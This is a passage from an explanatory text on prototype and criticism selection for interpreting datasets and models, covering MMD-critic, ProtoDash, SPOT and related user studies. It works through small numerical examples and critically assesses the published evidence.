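In the Python pilot, a group's prototype did not reveal its outliers. MMD-critic, a method that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2016, tries to show such examples as well. It first selects prototypes without using labels, then picks criticisms from the remaining examples. In a talk on the method, they described the prototypes as showing the majorities in a dataset and the criticisms as showing the minorities. The criticisms are included to keep viewers from over-generalising.

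The method is named after maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of examples differ. Here the two sets are the whole dataset and the list of prototypes.

### Comparing a dataset with its summary

A kernel gives every example a position in some space, so one can average the positions of all the examples, and separately those of the prototypes. The maximum mean discrepancy is the distance between the two averages. Multiplying out its square leaves only average similarities:

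squared discrepancy = average similarity between two examples − 2 × average similarity between an example and a prototype + average similarity between two prototypes

The averages include each example's similarity to itself. If every example were a prototype, all three averages would be equal and the discrepancy would be zero.

The kernel determines which differences between two distributions the discrepancy measures. With k(x, y) = xy, the position of a number is the number itself, so the discrepancy compares only the means. The pair 0 and 7 would be as good a summary of the seven points on a line as the pair 1 and 6, since both have a mean of 3.5. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

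Suppose that of 1,000 street scenes, 49% are sunny, 48% are cloudy and 3% are at night. For simplicity, let two scenes have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise. To get the squared discrepancy, take the difference between each group's share of the dataset and its share of the prototypes, square it, and add up the results. Five sunny and five cloudy prototypes give 0.01² + 0.02² + 0.03² = 0.0014. Replacing one of the cloudy scenes with a night scene gives 0.01² + 0.08² + 0.07² = 0.0114, which is about eight times as large.

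A fair share for the night scenes would be 0.3 of a prototype, which is closer to zero than to one, so the best ten prototypes by this measure include no night scene. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the collection has none, even though the summary is as faithful as ten equally weighted images can be. This is a good argument for adding criticisms.

### Relevance minus redundancy

The average similarity between two examples does not depend on the prototypes. Minimising the squared discrepancy is therefore the same as maximising the difference between two other quantities:

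relevance = 2 × average similarity between an example and a prototype

redundancy = average similarity between two prototypes

Relevance favours examples in dense parts of the data, and redundancy counts against prototypes that resemble each other.

On the seven points, let the kernel be max(0, 1 − distance/2). Each point then has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to any point one unit away and 0 to everything farther off. The similarities of point 1 to the whole dataset add up to 2, because it has neighbours on both sides. Points 5 and 6 also have a total of 2, and the other four points have 1.5. The grand total is 12 over 49 pairings, so the average similarity between two examples is about 0.245. These are the results for four pairs of prototypes:

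| Prototypes | Relevance | Redundancy | Squared discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.173 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.245 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.571 | 0.750 | 0.423 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.495 |

Points 5 and 6 are as relevant as 1 and 5, but they are neighbours, so together they cover the rest of the data poorly. The pair 1 and 6 ties with 1 and 5 for the lowest discrepancy, and the tie again goes to the lower value. Greedy selection finds the best pair here by starting with 1, which ties with 5 and 6 as the best single prototype, and then adding 5.

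### Finding what the prototypes miss

To find criticisms, MMD-critic compares the dataset and the prototypes at each example x, using what statisticians call the witness function:

witness(x) = average similarity of x to all examples − average similarity of x to the prototypes

A positive value means the prototypes under-represent the data around x, and a negative value means they over-represent it. *Statistical Model Criticism Using Kernel Two Sample Tests* had already used this function to find where a statistical model most misrepresents its training data, and Kim and colleagues replaced the model with the prototypes.

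With 1 and 5 as prototypes, the point at 7 has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to the point at 6 and 0 to both prototypes. Its witness value is 1.5/7, or about 0.214. The other candidates' values are all within 0.036 of zero, so 7 is the first criticism. The prototypes have values of −0.214, but a prototype cannot also be a criticism.

MMD-critic picks the point at 7 because neither prototype is close to it. The point belongs to class A and is surrounded by class B, but the method doesn't use labels and would pick it even if it belonged to class B. If the tie had gone to 1 and 6, the criticism would have been the point at 4, an ordinary member of class B, with the same value of 0.214.

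Whether an example is a prototype or a criticism can also depend on how many prototypes the user asks for. If the user asks for three, greedy selection adds 7 as the third, and the squared discrepancy falls to 0.054. A criticism may therefore be an ordinary example that would have been a prototype if the list were slightly longer.

On its own, the witness function favours groups that the prototypes miss over single unusual examples. Among the 1,000 street scenes, the 30 night scenes each have a witness value of 0.03 when the prototypes are all daytime scenes. A single photograph unlike any other would have a value of only 0.001, because it resembles only itself among the 1,000 examples.

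MMD-critic ranks examples by the absolute witness value, so it can also pick one that the prototypes over-represent. To keep it from choosing several near-copies, Kim and colleagues add a diversity term, the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix. For two criticisms with similarity s to each other, and 1 to themselves, the term is

log(1 − s²)

This is 0 if the two points have no similarity and falls without limit as they become identical. If 7 is already a criticism, adding 6 would lower it by 0.288, because their similarity is 0.5. The points at 0, 2 and 4 have the same absolute witness value as 6 but no similarity to 7, so any of them would be a better second criticism.

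In this example, the penalty for similarity is larger than any of the witness values. When that happens, the method chooses later criticisms mostly because they differ from the earlier ones, so it may again choose isolated outliers.

### What the guarantee for greedy selection covers

Kim and colleagues use greedy selection for both lists and prove a guarantee for it under certain conditions. The objective must be submodular, meaning that adding an example to a set never helps more than adding it to a subset of that set would. This is a form of diminishing returns, as when a second photograph of a beach adds less to a summary than the first did. The objective must also be monotone, meaning that an extra example never lowers it, and zero for the empty set.

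For any objective with these properties, greedy selection of m examples reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This holds because adding all m examples of the best set to the current selection would close the whole gap to the best value. With diminishing returns, at least one of those examples must close at least 1/m of the gap if added alone, and the greedy step closes at least as much. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap remains, which is never more than 1/e. No efficient algorithm is guaranteed to reach a better fraction for all such objectives unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

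The conditions for MMD-critic's prototypes are very strict. Every example must have the same similarity to itself, and for n examples, the similarity between any two different ones can be at most this fraction of it, according to Kim and colleagues' theorem:

1 / (n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3)

For seven points the limit is 1/424, or about 0.0024, but the kernel in the example gives neighbours a similarity of 0.5. For the 7,291 postal digits the limit is about one part in 388 billion.

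A Gaussian kernel can satisfy these conditions if it is narrow enough, but then the similarity between almost any two different examples is near zero. Relevance minus redundancy is then close to 2/n − 1/m for any m prototypes. On the seven points, with a Gaussian kernel that just meets the limit, all 21 possible pairs of prototypes have values within 0.002 of one another. The guarantee therefore applies where the choice of prototypes hardly matters, and a kernel that assigns high similarity to two spaniels is far from meeting its conditions.

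Even under these conditions, the objective falls when the first prototype is added, before it starts to rise. The empty set has a value of 0 by definition, but a single prototype has a value of about 2/n − 1, which is negative for any dataset of more than two examples. The usual proof does not cover this initial drop.

Criticisms have a similar problem, because their objective is submodular but an extra criticism can lower it, as adding 6 would when 7 is already chosen. Greedy selection may still work well, and it finds the best pair among the seven points, but the 63% figure is not a reason to trust it on real data. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, 2017) removed the restriction on the kernel in a version that also weights each prototype.

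The user still has to choose the kernel and how many prototypes and criticisms to show. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models*, an entry in a catalogue of methods, lists these choices as limitations, along with the computation needed to compare examples in pairs. The billion images that Kim and colleagues imagine would produce about 10¹⁸ pairings. Software can make the method easier to run, but the research group DEEL's explanation library still leaves the user to choose the kernel and the number of prototypes.

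### Digits with and without labels

MMD-critic can use labels through its kernel. Kim and colleagues compared two kernels on the postal digits that Bien and Tibshirani had used. The "global" kernel is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, so selection is unsupervised. The "local" kernel also sets the similarity between images with different labels to zero, which makes selection supervised.

The local kernel gives a candidate no credit for nearby examples of other classes, but it doesn't penalise the candidate for them, as Bien and Tibshirani's method does. On the seven points, the candidate at 6 loses the credit for its neighbour at 7, which breaks the tie and leaves 1 and 5 as the only best pair.

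The point at 7 is still the first criticism, but its witness value falls from 0.214 to 0.143 because none of its neighbours belongs to its own class. With this kernel, labels make such a point stand out less, which may surprise someone looking for mislabelled examples.

Kim and colleagues measured the quality of the prototypes by using each set as a nearest-prototype classifier and plotting the test error for up to about 4,000 prototypes. They used k-medoids and Bien and Tibshirani's method as baselines. MMD-critic did about as well as the baselines or better, and its error fell especially fast over the first few prototypes, which matters more for an explanation than the error with thousands. The global kernel did slightly better than the local one, so using the labels to choose the prototypes did not help.

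Using the local kernel on the test images would have made the comparison unfair. Computing it for an image requires the image's label, and every prototype with a different label then has a similarity of zero, so the closest prototype would always have the right label. One of Kim and colleagues' peer reviewers raised this problem. According to a footnote in the published paper, the researchers used the global kernel for all the test images, whichever kernel had selected the prototypes.

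The result comes from one dataset and the margin is small. Images of the same numeral tend to have similar pixels, so the two kernels probably give most images the same close neighbours. Labels could matter more where the classes overlap, or where the measure of similarity reflects something other than the class. The global version still needs some labels, because a nearest-prototype classifier uses the label of every prototype. But someone with a large unlabelled collection could select the prototypes first and then label only those images.

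A simpler way to use labels is to run the method on one class at a time. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) did this when comparing explanations made by people with explanations made by machines. It took altered images that belong to a different class from the original, used MMD-critic to find prototypes of that class, and measured how close the altered images were to them. The prototypes served as a reference point for the researchers, not as an explanation for anyone.

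### Dogs in costumes

Kim and colleagues also ran MMD-critic on photographs of two dog breeds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They represented each photograph by an embedding of 2,048 numbers from a neural network and compared these embeddings rather than the pixels.

The prototypes looked like reasonable pictures of each breed. For one breed, the criticisms included a black-and-white photograph and two photographs of moving dogs. For the other, they included dogs wearing costumes, which Kim and colleagues call unusual but potentially frequent. Someone training a classifier on these photographs might well want to know about the costumes, which the prototypes alone would not reveal.

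The selection used no breed labels, but the embedding came from a network trained on ImageNet's labels. Labels therefore influenced which photographs counted as similar, as they did in Seldon's tutorial. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the selection with a different embedding, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Four people sort animals

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study with four participants, all men, to test whether the examples help people. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as the red fox and the kit fox, and a new photograph drawn at random from one of them. The participant had to say which group the photograph came from, as quickly and accurately as possible. Random guessing would be right one time in six.

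The groups appeared in one of four forms: prototypes only, prototypes with criticisms, randomly chosen images, or all the images, with 100 for each species. The first three forms had the same number of images, so criticisms took the place of some prototypes instead of adding to them. Every participant saw all four forms, in a balanced order to offset any effect of practice. These are the averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

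| Images shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 (0.80) |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Random images | 55% (38) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| All images | 56% (33) | 1.86 (0.67) |

Participants were no more accurate with all the images than with a small random sample, and they took about half a minute longer. One participant wrote that there was "less confusion" when they didn't have to search for patterns in a mass of pictures. Participants said they preferred prototypes with criticisms to either random images or the full set.

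There is very little evidence that criticisms help. Four participants each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice, which leaves 72 scored answers, or about 18 for each form. The gap between 87.5% and 75% therefore amounts to about two answers. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, the two averages have standard errors of roughly 10 and 20 percentage points. Criticisms also made people about 20 seconds slower per question. The number of participants is uncertain too, because the slides for Kim and colleagues' talk list three instead of four. Kim and colleagues call the study preliminary and promise a larger one.

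The peer reviewers also raised objections that adding participants would not have resolved. One called selecting criticisms a form of outlier detection and complained that Kim and colleagues had compared it only with methods for choosing prototypes, which made the baselines "straw-men". The street-scene example suggests that selecting criticisms differs from outlier detection, since the witness function ranks a neglected group above a lone outlier. But the example does not show which would be more useful to people, and Kim and colleagues later listed a comparison with outlier methods as future work.

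Another reviewer pointed out that people might have done just as well with prototypes and a few randomly chosen images instead of the criticisms. The pilot had no such condition, so its results cannot separate the benefit of well-chosen criticisms from the benefit of seeing some variety.

### A larger version of the test

Stock and Cisse (2017) ran the closest thing to a replication in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, six images from each of six ImageNet classes and asked which class a new image belonged to. They kept 1,600 answers after discarding those that took under 20 seconds or over three minutes.

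The images for each class were either six prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms. Stock and Cisse compared MMD-critic with their own method, which uses adversarial examples, images with tiny changes designed to make a classifier go wrong. Their method alters each image step by step. An image that the classifier still gets right after ten steps is a prototype, and one it gets wrong after a single step is a criticism. A simpler baseline used the classifier's confidence, taking images with a probability above 0.9 as prototypes and those below 0.1 as criticisms.

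| How the images were chosen | Six prototypes | Three prototypes, three criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial steps | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% |
| Classifier's confidence | 52.4% | 49.4% |

With six random images per class, people were right 49.8% of the time. The large advantage that MMD-critic had over random images in the pilot almost disappeared. In Stock and Cisse's results, criticisms lowered the score for two of the three methods, which contradicts their claim that criticisms always help.

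None of these differences is conclusive. Each figure has a reported standard deviation of about 3.2 points, roughly the sampling error expected for an average over some 230 answers. Even the largest gap, 7.3 points between the adversarial method with criticisms and the random images, is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

The images may have limited the scores. In another experiment in the paper, Stock and Cisse showed people images that the classifier ResNet-101 had got wrong according to their labels. For more than half of these images, at least four out of five people accepted the classifier's answer, often because the photograph contained several objects. A person sorting such photographs could also give a sensible answer that counted as an error.

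The task also does little to test the argument for criticisms, which are supposed to teach people about the uncommon kinds of image. A randomly drawn image is usually of a common kind, so replacing three prototypes with criticisms removes three pictures that might have resembled it. A better test would draw the new images from the uncommon kinds, or ask people directly whether the collection contains night scenes or dogs in costumes, but neither study did this.

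### Basketball players in ImageNet

Stock and Cisse then looked for biases in what an ImageNet classifier had learned. They used their adversarial selection for this instead of MMD-critic, because it had scored higher in the sorting task. They chose the class "basketball", whose images often include people, and counted how many images showed at least one Black person and how many showed at least one white person:

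| Images | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

The training images were nearly balanced by race, but the images that the classifier recognised most robustly were not. Stock and Cisse concluded that the classifier treated images of Black people as typical of basketball. As a check, they found pairs of similar photographs online that visibly differed mainly in skin colour. The classifier labelled all the photographs with a Black person as basketball and gave the matching photographs other labels.

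The pairs are stronger evidence than the percentages, because the images in the two lists could also differ in other ways, such as how clearly they show a jersey. Stock and Cisse did not establish the cause, but they suggested that Black people might be more common in the basketball images than in the other classes. If so, the classifier could learn the association even if the basketball class itself were balanced. They reported similar patterns elsewhere. For example, the classifier labelled some images of Asian people in red clothes as ping-pong balls.

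Counting Black and white players among prototypes that MMD-critic selected from the training images would probably not have revealed this bias. MMD-critic selects prototypes that match the distribution of the data, so a good set would show both groups about equally often. The imbalance appeared because Stock and Cisse chose images by the classifier's behaviour, so their lists explain the model rather than the dataset.

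The classifier dates from the mid-2010s, and researchers have since looked for more systematic ways to explain such errors. *ImageNet X Understanding Model Mistakes with Factor of Variation Annotations* argues that benchmarks record a model's mistakes but don't show whether an unusual pose, an unfamiliar colour or dark lighting caused them.

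## Adult census and health surveys: comparing two datasets

MMD-critic chooses prototypes from the dataset they represent and weights them equally. ProtoDash, which Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi introduced in 2017, can choose examples from one dataset to represent another, and it gives each example its own weight. A hospital could use ProtoDash to find which of its patients best represent the respondents to a national health survey. If even the best matches were poor, the hospital would learn that its patients differ from the national population.

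The target is the dataset the examples are meant to represent, and the source is the dataset they come from. One dataset can be both.

### Weights and gradients

Like MMD-critic, ProtoDash tries to make the maximum mean discrepancy between the target and the prototypes as small as possible. This is the same as maximising

Σ w(j) μ(j) − ½ Σ Σ w(i) w(j) k(i, j), with every w(j) ≥ 0

Here w(j) is the weight of source example j, and μ(j) is its average similarity to the target. The two parts of the formula correspond to MMD-critic's relevance and redundancy. The weights need not add up to 1, but they can't be negative. Otherwise the best fit might subtract one patient from another, which would make little sense as a summary.

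The obvious greedy method, ProtoGreedy, tries out every remaining candidate at each step. For each one it works out the best weights for the longer list, which means solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. Choosing ten prototypes from 1,000 examples takes 9,955 of these problems. ProtoDash solves only ten, because it first ranks the candidates by a much simpler quantity, the gradient:

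gradient(j) = μ(j) − Σ w(i) k(i, j)

The gradient measures how fast the objective rises as candidate j's weight increases from zero. ProtoDash adds the candidate with the largest gradient, then recalculates all the weights.

The candidate with the largest gradient has the largest guaranteed gain in the objective, though another candidate may have a larger actual gain. To see why, suppose every example has a similarity of 1 to itself, and a candidate has gradient g. Giving it a weight of a, without changing the other weights, raises the objective by ag − a²/2. This is largest when a = g, where the gain is g²/2. Adjusting the other weights can only increase this gain.

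The gradient is also MMD-critic's witness function, with weighted prototypes instead of equal ones. An example that MMD-critic would show as a criticism may therefore be ProtoDash's next prototype. On the seven points, with the same kernel as before, ProtoDash chooses 1 and 5 with weights of 0.286 each, then 7 with a weight of 0.214. MMD-critic's first criticism was also 7.

Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi suggest that the examples with the lowest weights can serve as criticisms, so that one ranked list contains both prototypes and criticisms. But a low weight can also mean that an example repeats another. The fourth prototype on the seven points is 0, which tied with 2 and 4, and its weight is only 0.095 because it is so similar to 1. Ranking by weight would make this ordinary member of class A a stronger criticism than the isolated A at 7.

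### A guarantee for every kernel

Letting the weights vary means that the objective is no longer submodular, so two examples can add more together than the sum of what each would add alone. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi prove that it is weakly submodular. The separate gains always add up to at least a fraction γ of the joint gain, where γ is above zero. ProtoGreedy then reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible value. For ProtoDash, the guaranteed share is

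1 − e^(−(3c/4C)γ)

where c and C are bounds on how sharply the objective curves. This holds for any positive definite kernel, whereas the guarantee for MMD-critic requires nearly all similarities to be close to zero.

The size of the guarantee depends on the data, though. In the best case, γ is 1 and c equals C, and the guaranteed share is about 53%. Near-copies make c small. If just two photographs of spaniels have a similarity of 0.99, c is at most 0.01 and the guaranteed share falls below 1%. In the experiments, ProtoDash did about as well as the slower ProtoGreedy, which is better evidence for using it than the theorem is.

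### Skewed digits and loyal shoppers

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The source was 1,500 randomly chosen images, and each target had 5,420 other images. In one target, every digit made up about 10% of the images. In the rest, a single digit made up 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100%. Each method chose 200 prototypes, beyond which adding more improved the objective very little. Each target image was then classified by its nearest prototype.

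ProtoDash was slightly less accurate than k-medoids at first, but as the skew increased, its accuracy rose sharply while that of its closest competitors barely changed. When the target contained a single digit, ProtoDash assigned all of its weight to source images of that digit.

This comparison favours ProtoDash, because the other methods summarised the source without using the target. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the quality of the selected images. If every target image is a 3, a list containing only 3s will classify them all correctly, even if the listed 3s are badly written. In a fairer test, MMD-critic could use the target too. ProtoDash was still more accurate, but at full skew it was only about 10% more likely to choose the right digit, even after selecting two or three times as many images as it needed and keeping those with the largest weights.

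The second experiment used records of about 80 million customers of a large retailer, including about 2 million loyalty customers. ProtoDash selected about 1.5 million regular customers to represent the loyalty group. The researchers trained a model on both groups' 2016 records to predict spending, then tested it on the 2015 spending of 9,878 people who had become loyalty customers in 2016. The model's error was less than half the error with customers chosen by the adapted MMD-critic. It was also lower than when all the regular customers were used, perhaps because they vastly outnumber the loyalty group. ProtoDash ran more than three times as fast as ProtoGreedy.

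There were 1.5 million prototypes, too many to read, so the researchers sent the retailer's experts the 100 with the largest weights. The experts replied that 83 of these people had become loyalty customers in 2017. That is far above chance, since the 9,878 known cases from the year before amount to about one regular customer in 8,000. But the prototypes' weighted averages were also in the top 1% of regular customers for visits and the top 2% for spending. A list of the 100 most frequent visitors might have done as well, and the researchers did not try one. The experts also did not report whether the list had taught them anything.

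### Forty health questionnaires

The health data came from questionnaires on subjects such as diet, depression, income and early childhood, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used in 2013 and 2014. A public health expert working with the researchers wanted to know which questionnaires were most important, so that people might have fewer to fill in, and which best represented each other.

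ProtoDash chose ten prototypes from each of 40 questionnaires. The researchers then measured how well each set of ten represented each of the other 39 questionnaires, which makes 1,560 comparisons. A questionnaire counted as important if its prototypes represented the others well on average.

The expert named the ten questionnaires he considered most important. ProtoDash and ProtoGreedy matched his list more closely than the other methods did. This is modest support, because it depends on one collaborator's opinion, and two random lists of ten from the 40 questionnaires would share 2.5 on average.

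The claim that published studies validate the findings is weaker still. The prototypes from the early childhood questionnaire represented the income questionnaire best, and the paper's introduction says this shows that early childhood "most affects" income. To validate this, it cites an article in *The Atlantic* about declining social mobility, "Poor at 20, Poor for Life", whose title refers to people's position at age 20, not in early childhood. The second supposed match is between a *New York Times* report on rising death rates among middle-aged white Americans and the demographic questionnaire, where many of the highest-weighted prototypes were white Americans with at most a two-year college degree.

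Neither article tested a ranking of questionnaires. A set of prototypes can match the answers to another questionnaire even if the two subjects have no causal link. With 1,560 comparisons to choose from, some are bound to fit a news story. The method also requires both datasets to have the same features, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers made answers about income comparable with answers about early childhood.

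### Matching each example to a prototype

Maximum mean discrepancy compares averages, so it does not match individual prototypes to the target examples they represent. Optimal transport provides this matching. It measures the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where each movement is the share of the data moved multiplied by the distance it travels.

*SPOT* (Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra, 2021) looks for the prototypes with the lowest transport cost to the target. Because the prototypes can have any weights, the optimal plan matches every target example with its closest prototype. A prototype's weight is then the share of target examples matched to it, which is easier to interpret than a weight from ProtoDash. If the source and the target are the same dataset, the problem reduces to k-medoids. On the seven points, 1 has weight 3/7 and 5 has weight 4/7.

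The greedy version, SPOTgreedy, turns each distance into a similarity by subtracting it from a constant larger than any distance in the data. The total similarity is monotone and submodular, so greedy selection always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total. The guarantee is less impressive in terms of distance. If similarity is 8 minus distance on the seven points, greedy selection picks 4 and 1, with a total similarity of 48 out of a possible 50, or 96%. But its total distance is 8, a third more than the best pair's total of 6.

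*Prototype Selection*, a tutorial for the InterpretML software library, uses SPOTgreedy to choose 20 images of digits. It first gives every target image the same weight, then gives each 3 90 times the weight of any other digit. If a tenth of the target images are 3s, they carry about 91% of the total weight, so most of the prototypes should be 3s. A user can steer the summary in the same way towards a group that matters for reasons outside the data, such as patients with a rare disease.

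### Men and women in the Adult census data

A single set of prototypes can also be used to compare two datasets. In *What is different between these datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) assign every example in both datasets to its closest prototype. For each prototype, they compare the share of each dataset assigned to it and the average distance of those examples from it. A difference in shares means one dataset has proportionally more examples of that kind. A difference in distance means the prototype fits one dataset's examples better.

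Suppose the two classes among the seven points are separate datasets, with 1 and 5 as the prototypes. Three of the four A points and none of the B points are closest to 1, so the share of points closest to that prototype differs by 75 percentage points. The remaining A point, at 7, is 2 away from prototype 5, while the B points are 2/3 away on average.

Babbar and colleagues applied this to the men and women in the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. They used three features: age, education and whether the person earned at least $50,000 a year. For this small case, they built nine synthetic profiles instead of selecting real people. They combined low, middle and high values of age and education from the men's records, then used a small decision tree to fill in the income. Each profile could be replaced by the closest real record.

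Men and women were about equally far from the profiles on average, but the shares of men and women closest to individual profiles differed considerably. A larger share of men than of women were closest to the profile of a person of about 40 with a bachelor's degree and a high income. Babbar and colleagues conclude that the female dataset has fewer middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree and a high income.

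Simple statistics show much of this difference. In the researchers' table, 291 of 1,000 men had high incomes, compared with 101 of 1,000 women. Average education was nearly the same, at 10.1 for men and 9.9 for women on the dataset's scale, and the women were almost four years younger on average. The profile combines the three features into one recognisable person, but the difference in shares does not show which feature is responsible.

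The same toolbox also finds influential examples. In the Adult data, these were 50 women whose removal would make the features that predict income more similar for men and women. They were 46 years old on average and well educated, yet 38 of them earned less than $50,000. A short list of typical women could easily leave this group out.

Prototypes are more useful when the features mean little by themselves. Babbar and colleagues compared 16,058 pulse signals from smartwatches with 3,000 simulated ones. The simulated signals were about as close to the prototypes as the real ones, but too few resembled two of the prototypes and too many resembled a third. The researchers could see from the underrepresented prototypes that the simulator needed more varied noise, which an average signal would probably not have shown.

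### Fewer prototypes, wider neighbourhoods

A shorter list of prototypes is quicker to read, but each prototype has to represent a wider neighbourhood of more varied examples. Babbar and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between interpretability, which they measure by the number of prototypes, and faithfulness, which they measure by the average distance of examples from their prototype. They plotted one against the other for the men and women in the Adult dataset, and the average distance fell as the number of prototypes rose.

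More prototypes can never make the average distance longer, so the useful information is in how quickly the curve flattens. The seven points give a small version of it, both for the best possible set of each size and for greedy selection:

| Prototypes | Lowest total distance | Saving | Greedy total distance | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | | 15 | |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
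| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

With one prototype, at 4, all seven points share a neighbourhood, and the farthest is 4 from the prototype. With two prototypes, at 1 and 5, the neighbourhoods have three and four members, none more than 2 from its prototype. After that, the improvements are small. Each prototype beyond the third reduces the total distance by 1, until all seven points are prototypes and the total is 0.

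A larger best set may leave out prototypes from a smaller one. For example, the best single prototype, 4, is not in the best pair. Someone who asks for one more example may therefore get a partly different list and have to revise an impression based on the first example. Greedy selection avoids this problem because it only adds to the list, but its pair is worse.

Average distance also measures only how well the prototypes fit each dataset, whereas Babbar and colleagues set out to show how the two datasets differ. With a single prototype, every point in both datasets is closest to it, so the datasets' shares are equal however different they are. Even with several prototypes, a neighbourhood can hide differences. If it contains both young and old low earners, and one dataset has more of the young while the other has more of the old, the two differences can cancel out in the shares.

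### Where to stop

ProtoDash and SPOTgreedy can stop automatically when the next prototype would improve the objective by less than a chosen amount, and some methods for random forests also stop automatically. The user must still choose the amount, and the resulting number of prototypes can depend on the search method. Suppose a user of the seven-point data wants to stop when another prototype would save less than 3. Using the best set of each size gives two prototypes, because a third saves only 2. Greedy selection gives three, because its second prototype was a poor choice and the third makes up for it.

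A threshold of this kind is also set without regard to the reader. In the ProtoDash experiments, the researchers stopped adding prototypes when the gains became small, which gave ten for each questionnaire, 200 for the digits and 1.5 million for the retailer. All three numbers may suit the data, but only the sets of ten are small enough for a person to study.

Babbar and colleagues recommend looking at the data to choose the number of prototypes. For a table, they suggest drawing a two-dimensional map of the examples and counting the clusters, and for images and signals, starting with many prototypes and reducing the number until they no longer repeat each other. Four prototypes for each of two sets of mammograms were enough to show that one set had denser tissue. For two collections of pictures of office and household objects, they used 200 prototypes each. These included 64 of the 65 kinds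 of object, but a reader would have to look through 400 pictures.

Other researchers choose the number of prototypes from experience. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), which presents a scoring system for prototype methods, uses four throughout. In its worked example, two of the six clusters in the data have no representative prototype, though four may still be a good number for readers.

The most direct evidence about what readers want comes from interviews with seven loan and risk officers at financial institutions in Malta, reported in *An Explanation Framework for Interpretable Credit Scoring* (Demajo, Vella and Dingli, 2021). The officers saw a loan application, a model's decision and two past applications that ProtoDash had chosen as prototypes. Only two of the seven thought two prototypes were enough. Most said three or four would be more useful.

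ProtoDash selected six prototypes for each application, but the researchers showed only the two with the largest weights. They did not test whether showing three or four led to better decisions. The tasks could not have revealed an improvement, because the officers agreed with the model in every task, whichever explanation they saw. Six of the seven officers also said the explanation with two prototypes was detailed enough, so the request for more looks like a mild preference.

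The prototypes in this study explained individual decisions, so the result may not apply to summaries of a whole dataset. A summary may need more examples because its readers need to see the dataset's variety, not just a few close comparisons for judging one application.

Adding prototypes might not have satisfied the officers anyway. They liked prototypes least of the three kinds of explanation, rating them 3.3 out of 5 for clarifying the decision, against 4.1 for a short rule about the application and 4.5 for a decision tree describing the model. Two officers objected to comparing loan applications at all, because every case is different and even a good applicant can default after an unexpected event. The officers were also unfamiliar with the dataset, which, according to Demajo and colleagues, made all the explanations harder to understand.

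### Counting what people have to read

The number of prototypes is a reasonable measure of interpretability when the examples are of the same kind, since four photographs of dogs take longer to look at than two. It is much less useful for comparing different kinds of data. A person can take in four photographs at a glance but has to read a table one value at a time. The loan dataset has 24 features, so an application and two prototypes fill a table of about 72 values, and four prototypes would bring the total to about 120.

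Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, make this point about tables in general. They warn that too many prototypes overload a reader, but so can one row with 500 columns. They prefer to show parts of examples, such as a few related features that together describe an expensive house, but acknowledge that few methods can yet find such parts automatically in tables.

Simpler ways to shorten a row already exist. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which describes a toolkit that includes ProtoDash, scores how closely a prototype matches a case on each feature:

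match = e^(−difference / standard deviation of the feature)

An identical value scores 1, and a value one standard deviation away scores about 0.37. A reader can then focus on the highest-scoring features, which show why the prototype is similar. However, a low-scoring feature may be why the comparison is misleading.

Babbar and colleagues instead keep only a few features of each prototype, preferring those that vary little among its neighbours. For a dataset of loan applicants, they describe four cluster averages using four features each. The resulting 16 values are fewer than the 24 in a single complete application, so by this measure all four averages together are easier to read than one full example. But when the researchers kept fewer features, the order of the neighbours by distance matched the original order less well.

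The number of prototypes also doesn't reflect their weights. *ShapShift* (2026), which explains differences between datasets by subgroups instead of examples, measures simplicity by entropy, which is lower when a few factors carry most of the weight. By this measure, a list of ten prototypes would be simple if one had a weight of 91% and the others 1% each. Entropy describes how concentrated the explanation is, but someone reading the whole list would still have to read ten examples.

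When the records describe people, each additional prototype also exposes one more person. Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that real medical or financial records used as prototypes can reveal private information.

They also call for experiments that vary the size of an explanation and measure people's performance and response times. The animal-sorting pilot by Kim and colleagues came close by comparing a few random images with 100 of each species, but it did not compare short lists of different lengths, such as two prototypes with four.

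## Random forests: prototypes chosen by the model's own similarity

With MMD-critic and ProtoDash, the user chooses the measure of similarity. If that measure comes from a trained model, the same kind of selection can show which cases the model treats as alike. Random forests suit this approach because every trained forest provides a measure of similarity as a by-product.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on an answer. Each tree sorts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 50, until the case reaches an end point, or leaf, which holds the tree's answer. The trees differ because each one trains on a random sample of the data that repeats some cases and omits others, and each question can use only a random subset of the features. A person can read a single tree, but a forest may contain a thousand, which is too many to read.

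Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, measured how close two cases are by counting shared leaves:

proximity = number of trees in which both cases reach the same leaf / number of trees

The distance between the cases is 1 minus their proximity.

### Five trees and seven points

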